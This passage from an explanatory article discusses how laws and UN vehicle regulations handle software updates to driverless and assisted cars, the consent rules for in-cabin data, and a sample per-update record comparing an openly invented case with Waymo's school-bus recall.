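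A recall does little to correct passengers' expectations. Waymo said in its report that it had no owners to notify, because it owned every affected car. Riders therefore got no notice under the rules that the cars' behaviour had changed. A change in driving style that isn't a defect, such as greater assertiveness, doesn't need a recall.

When Bindley's article appeared, California police could not cite a driverless car. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, lets an officer send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, normally within 72 hours. This gives the regulator a record of violations that does not depend on a school district's cameras, though the notice isn't a fine. The department can also restrict where driverless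 cars operate. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones.

The United Nations' vehicle rules, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other places but not in the United States, deal with updates more directly. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer needs a certified process for managing software updates. It must assess whether an update affects a system that the authorities have approved and, if so, seek approval for the change. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the car must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user the purpose of the update and any changes to the car's functions.

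UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The system must check that the driver is engaged and warn them if not. The manufacturer may not describe the system misleadingly, and it must monitor and report safety-critical events after release. Neither regulation requires the manufacturer to measure whether drivers' trust fits the new version.

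### Feedback from inside the cabin

Several of the trust measures depend on data that people may not want to share, such as video of their eyes, voice notes and estimates of their emotions. If a maker relies on consent to use this data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires that consent to be specific, informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. A driver who agrees to a camera that checks for drowsiness has therefore not agreed to let the maker train a reward model on the footage. The EU's General Safety Regulation is stricter about the attention-warning systems it makes compulsory, which may keep only the data they need, must delete it immediately after processing and may not pass it to third parties. A maker that wants to study glances over several months needs a separate arrangement with the driver.

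An owner can't consent for everyone in the car. A voice note may record a child in the back seat, and a taxi passenger may never have seen the settings. The maker can reduce the problem by processing video in the car and sending only a result, such as "looked away for three seconds". It should also make feedback optional for each trip, and the quality and price of the ride shouldn't depend on whether people give it.

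Protecting privacy makes this research harder, because anchor sets and repeated questions require the maker to keep recordings and recognise the same person months later. If someone withdraws consent, the maker can delete their ratings, but removing their influence from a trained model may require retraining. People who agree to share cabin data may trust the maker more than those who refuse do, so the maker should report what proportion agreed before and after each update.

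### A record for each change

Because a car may receive dozens of updates, the maker should write a one-page record of each before release and complete it afterwards. The first example below is invented, and the second contains what Waymo disclosed in the recall report about its November 2025 fix.

| | Earlier braking beside parked vans (invented) | Waymo's school-bus fix |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that prompted it | 340 complaints of sharp braking | More frequent passes of stopped school buses |
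| Who gave it | 210 drivers in two cities, all of whom consented | Waymo's own monitoring; police had also issued citations |
| What the maker altered | Driving policy slows sooner; messages unchanged | Moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped |
| Tests passed | 2,000 recorded passes, 150 with a hidden cyclist; none broke a safety or legal limit | "Successful validation", with no details |
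| Reliance where the car can cope | 70% before, 78% after | Not given |
| Reliance where it cannot cope | 35% before, 34% after | Not given |
| Condition for rollback | Any breach of a limit, or a rise of 5 points in the row above | Not given |

A recall report is meant to describe a defect and its remedy, so Waymo may have had a rollback condition that the report left out. But outsiders, including the Austin school district, can't tell from the report what result would have made the company take its cars off a school route.
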